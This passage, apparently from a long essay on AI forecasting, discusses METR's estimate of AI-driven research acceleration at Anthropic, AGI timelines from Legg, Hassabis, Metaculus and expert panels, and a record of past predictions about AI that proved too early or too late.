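METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other evidence for AI's role is harder to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

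Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes from this output that coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher achieved, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption is doubtful because agents can easily produce long code.

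METR's finding about computation does not rule out the economists Imas and Garicano's explanation, which stresses higher spending and other inputs. A company can also hire more people, run more experiments or buy more data. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The two explanations can both be partly right, and Imas and Garicano do not say how large AI's share is.

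The starting point is also a problem, because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, as METR warns in a summary translated in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR also notes that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's numbers fit that reading, since its internal index has risen only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for the whole frontier. If AI assistance had doubled research speed everywhere, one would expect more than 17% from a company whose researchers use agents so heavily.

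Unreleased models are the best evidence against treating the acceleration as a single jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought in spring 2026 that it was too early to tell, because Claude Mythos was only one data point and an unusually large increase in training computation might have explained it. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump in November, but that Anthropic's unreleased internal models rule it out. Adding those models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

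METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research and adds that "it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

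A changing rate matters more when the target is further away. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take 16 months instead of 20. If each takes 10% more time, five doublings take 24 months. Reaching a month-long task takes nine doublings, which would take between about 25 and 57 months under the same assumptions. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within a year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

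### What forecasters now expect

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, has one of the longest-running forecasts. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and he repeated the figure in 2023, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. He now applies it to "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. To pass his proposed test, a system has to complete a broad set of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it have to search for months without finding a weak point.

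Keeping the same number for fifteen years usually implies a change of mind, because the chance of AGI by a fixed date should fall as the date approaches without it. Someone who had spread the 50% evenly over the years from 2011 to the end of 2028 would have been down to about 12% by September 2026. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says Legg was still "comfortable" with 50% that month. He must have taken developments since 2011 as strong evidence that AGI was coming, or have expected it late in the period all along.

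Inc. Russia then reported that Legg had raised the figure to 65% after the results in mathematics and physics of late November. The report doesn't quote him, and its Russian wording could mean either "by 2028" or "before 2028". The second would be a much bolder claim. The moderate rise from 50% to 65% implies that Legg considers the November results a little under twice as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

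Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his forecast up faster. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years. In May 2026 he expected it around 2030, and by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029. His January definition of AGI included physical skill and every human cognitive ability, up to inventing a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. If he still uses that definition, his new date is far more ambitious than Legg's. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, shares the January definition and expects no AGI this decade.

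Metaculus, a site where thousands of people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, has two popular questions about when general AI will arrive. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the easier one requires an AI that can pass a university entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one requires an AI that can answer expert questions in any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. In both, the AI must also pass a Turing test and explain its choices. In July 2026 the site's forecasts were August 2028 for the easier version and October 2032 for the harder one, so the same crowd put the two versions of "general AI" about four years apart.

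The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a much later date. In the institute's April and May 2026 survey, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Reporters often leave out this condition. Someone who held both median expert views would see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra came out.

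| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | An AI that passes an entrance test, a Turing test and some games | August 2028 |
| Legg | An agent that can do most people's typical cognitive tasks | 50% by 2028; reportedly now 65% |
| Hassabis | Every human cognitive ability, if his January definition still applies | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question | Expert answers in any subject, programming and some physical assembly | October 2032 |
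| Marcus | Every human cognitive ability | Not before 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 |

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In its fast version, software agents can by now complete tasks that take a person months, and by the end of 2027 they can complete tasks that take more than a year. On METR's longest tasks, recent models can do what takes a person about a working week. If "months" means at least two, the scenario's tasks are eight or nine times longer than that, which puts the models about a year behind if task length doubles every four months. But Mowshowitz points out that, by METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, Anthropic is several months ahead of the same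 scenario. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts, and in April 2026 it put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

Company targets are narrower. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman told a conference on 1 December that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 (ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026)), but that prediction is too vague to score.

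### Dates that came and went

AI researchers have made confident forecasts since the field began. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. By Simon's deadline of 1985, the best programs could not hold a conversation or recognise a cat in a photo.

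The deadlines for some more recent forecasts have also passed. In April 2024 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, expected AI to be smarter than the smartest person, probably in 2025 and otherwise within two years. In April 2026, when the two years ended, the leading models scored about half a percent on ARC-AGI-3. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026 Anthropic put the AI-written share of its own merged code at over 80%. Amodei was too early by months, compared with at least four decades for Simon.

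OpenAI, by contrast, says it met its target of having an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI's definition requires people to direct the work, and they still often had to step in during longer tasks. The company also set the target and judged the result itself, and an outside judge might have reached a different verdict.

### Tasks that fell early

People have also been badly wrong in the other direction, mostly about particular tasks. In the 2016 survey, 352 machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander scored their answers in 2023 and found them too early on six and too late on six. The researchers correctly predicted the year AI would be able to write a good school history essay.

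When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, the new panel did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than its median forecast, and the panel had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. ChatGPT reached five of the nine three months after the survey closed, though the panel had expected those five to take four to ten years. AI had already reached some milestones before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the panel expected that to happen in 2027.

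Alexander suspects that the experts were expressing how hard a task sounded, so a task of medium difficulty would seem five to ten years away whenever they were asked. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical forecast date for a milestone moved three years later, about halfway between staying fixed and staying the same number of years away. The wording of the question mattered even more. The 2016 panel expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated, which is nearly the same thing, until 2138.

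The 2016 panel's forecasts also look worse now than they did in 2023. That panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and the 2022 panel expected it in 2037. If the Riemann proof counts, even with a mathematician's help, their dates were 40 and 11 years too late. Any early scoring of long-range forecasts can miss errors like these, because nobody can tell yet which distant dates are too late.

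Individual experts have made the same mistake with benchmarks. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished math problems on which the best model scored about 2%. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as predicting that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". About a month later, OpenAI announced a score of 25%. By September 2026 it reported 97.6% for Astra on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to the AGI Society.

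Forecasters who study AI for a living did no better at predicting how much it would speed up research. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who publishes detailed forecasts, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then estimated a speed-up of about two times.

Hanson's survey has a mixed record. Cardie's 20% for language processing implied further progress of about one percentage point a year, or less than 15 points by 2026. But GPT-5 received full marks for reading and writing in the Hendrycks table. Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning also looks too low, at least for the letter-string puzzles common in that research, such as working out what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". A language model of the early 2020s got nine out of ten right in an informal trial. Dollar's estimate of less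 than 1% for robotic grasping looks much more reasonable beside RoboJEPA's 27% success rate at moving a single object. The straight-line method failed where researchers could train on huge amounts of text, but it has not clearly failed in robotics, where data is scarce.

### LeCun's table

LeCun made the best-known failed prediction that AI would never do something. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he pointed out that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He argued that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn this because it is too obvious for anyone to write down. By early 2023, OpenAI's text-trained models were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

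One defence of him is that the interview itself put the explanation into text. That might explain why models got his exact example right, but they could also handle variations on it. A better defence is that a right answer about a table doesn't show reliable physical understanding, just as the planet model's accurate orbits didn't show that it had learned gravity. But that is a different claim from the one he made, and he would have had to make it in advance.

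He wrongly assumed that text can teach only what it states. Many sentences depend on the fact without explaining it, such as one in which someone bumps a table and the coffee spills, or one in which two people carry a table out with the plates still on it. A network can predict such sentences better if it learns what they have in common. Othello-GPT similarly used lists of moves to learn the colours of the pieces on a board it had never seen.

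### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus agreed on ten tasks in advance for his bet with Brundage, which protects him against the charge of changing his criteria later. The bet runs to the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game, writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check, and writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

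So far, AI appears to have completed none of the ten tasks. That count comes from Marcus, who gave it at Astra's launch in September and is a party to the bet. A neutral judge might find two tasks close. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, although commercial games are much richer than those on a 64×64 grid. Claude's millions of lines of Lean and Astra's part in checking OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof are relevant to the task of converting proofs. But that task requires a system to convert arbitrary proofs from the literature, and two celebrated examples don't establish that one can.

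Passing the test requires success on eight of ten tasks, three of which call for a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay and a Nobel-level discovery. A system that did everything else would score seven and fail, so passing requires at least one achievement that few people ever manage. Forrester's objection that the test partly measures superintelligence is therefore fair. Failing it in 2027 would not show that AI falls short of an ordinary professional, and a score of seven would be stronger evidence of generality than the official fail would suggest.

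### What became of "cannot"

Optimists have mostly been wrong about when machines would do everything, and pessimists about when they would do particular tasks. Both errors can come from overestimating how much general intelligence a task needs. Simon could watch a program prove theorems and conclude that machines would soon do everything else people can do. The 2022 panel could see that this was still far off and conclude that a good essay must be years away too. So when AI passes a test sooner than anyone expected, forecasters should move their AGI date by less than they feel inclined to.

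The list of refuted claims about what AI can't do also gives a biased picture. One success refutes such a claim, but no number of failures proves it, so the list can only grow. A fair count has to include the doubts that have held up so far. Nobody has shown that a current model keeps what it learns from one week to the next as a person does, and household robots still can't clear a table reliably.

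The reason behind a claim is a better guide than the record of the person who makes it. Nobody has overturned the mathematical limit on tracking five cups in a single pass, but it never justified some people's broader conclusion that models cannot track the cups at all, because models can write down their steps. LeCun also gave a reason for his claim about the table, but it concerned what text contains, and he had not tested it. The experts on the 2022 panel had little more than an impression that the tasks were hard.

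A sceptic who thinks programs cannot simulate a world can make that claim testable by naming a task and a date. ARC-AGI-3 was close to such a test. Its designers expected it to be hard for AI and easy for people, but the best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. A replacement would have to cover what ARC-AGI-3's games leave out, such as hidden state, chance and changing goals. Its designers would also have to say, before the results come in, what a pass would prove.
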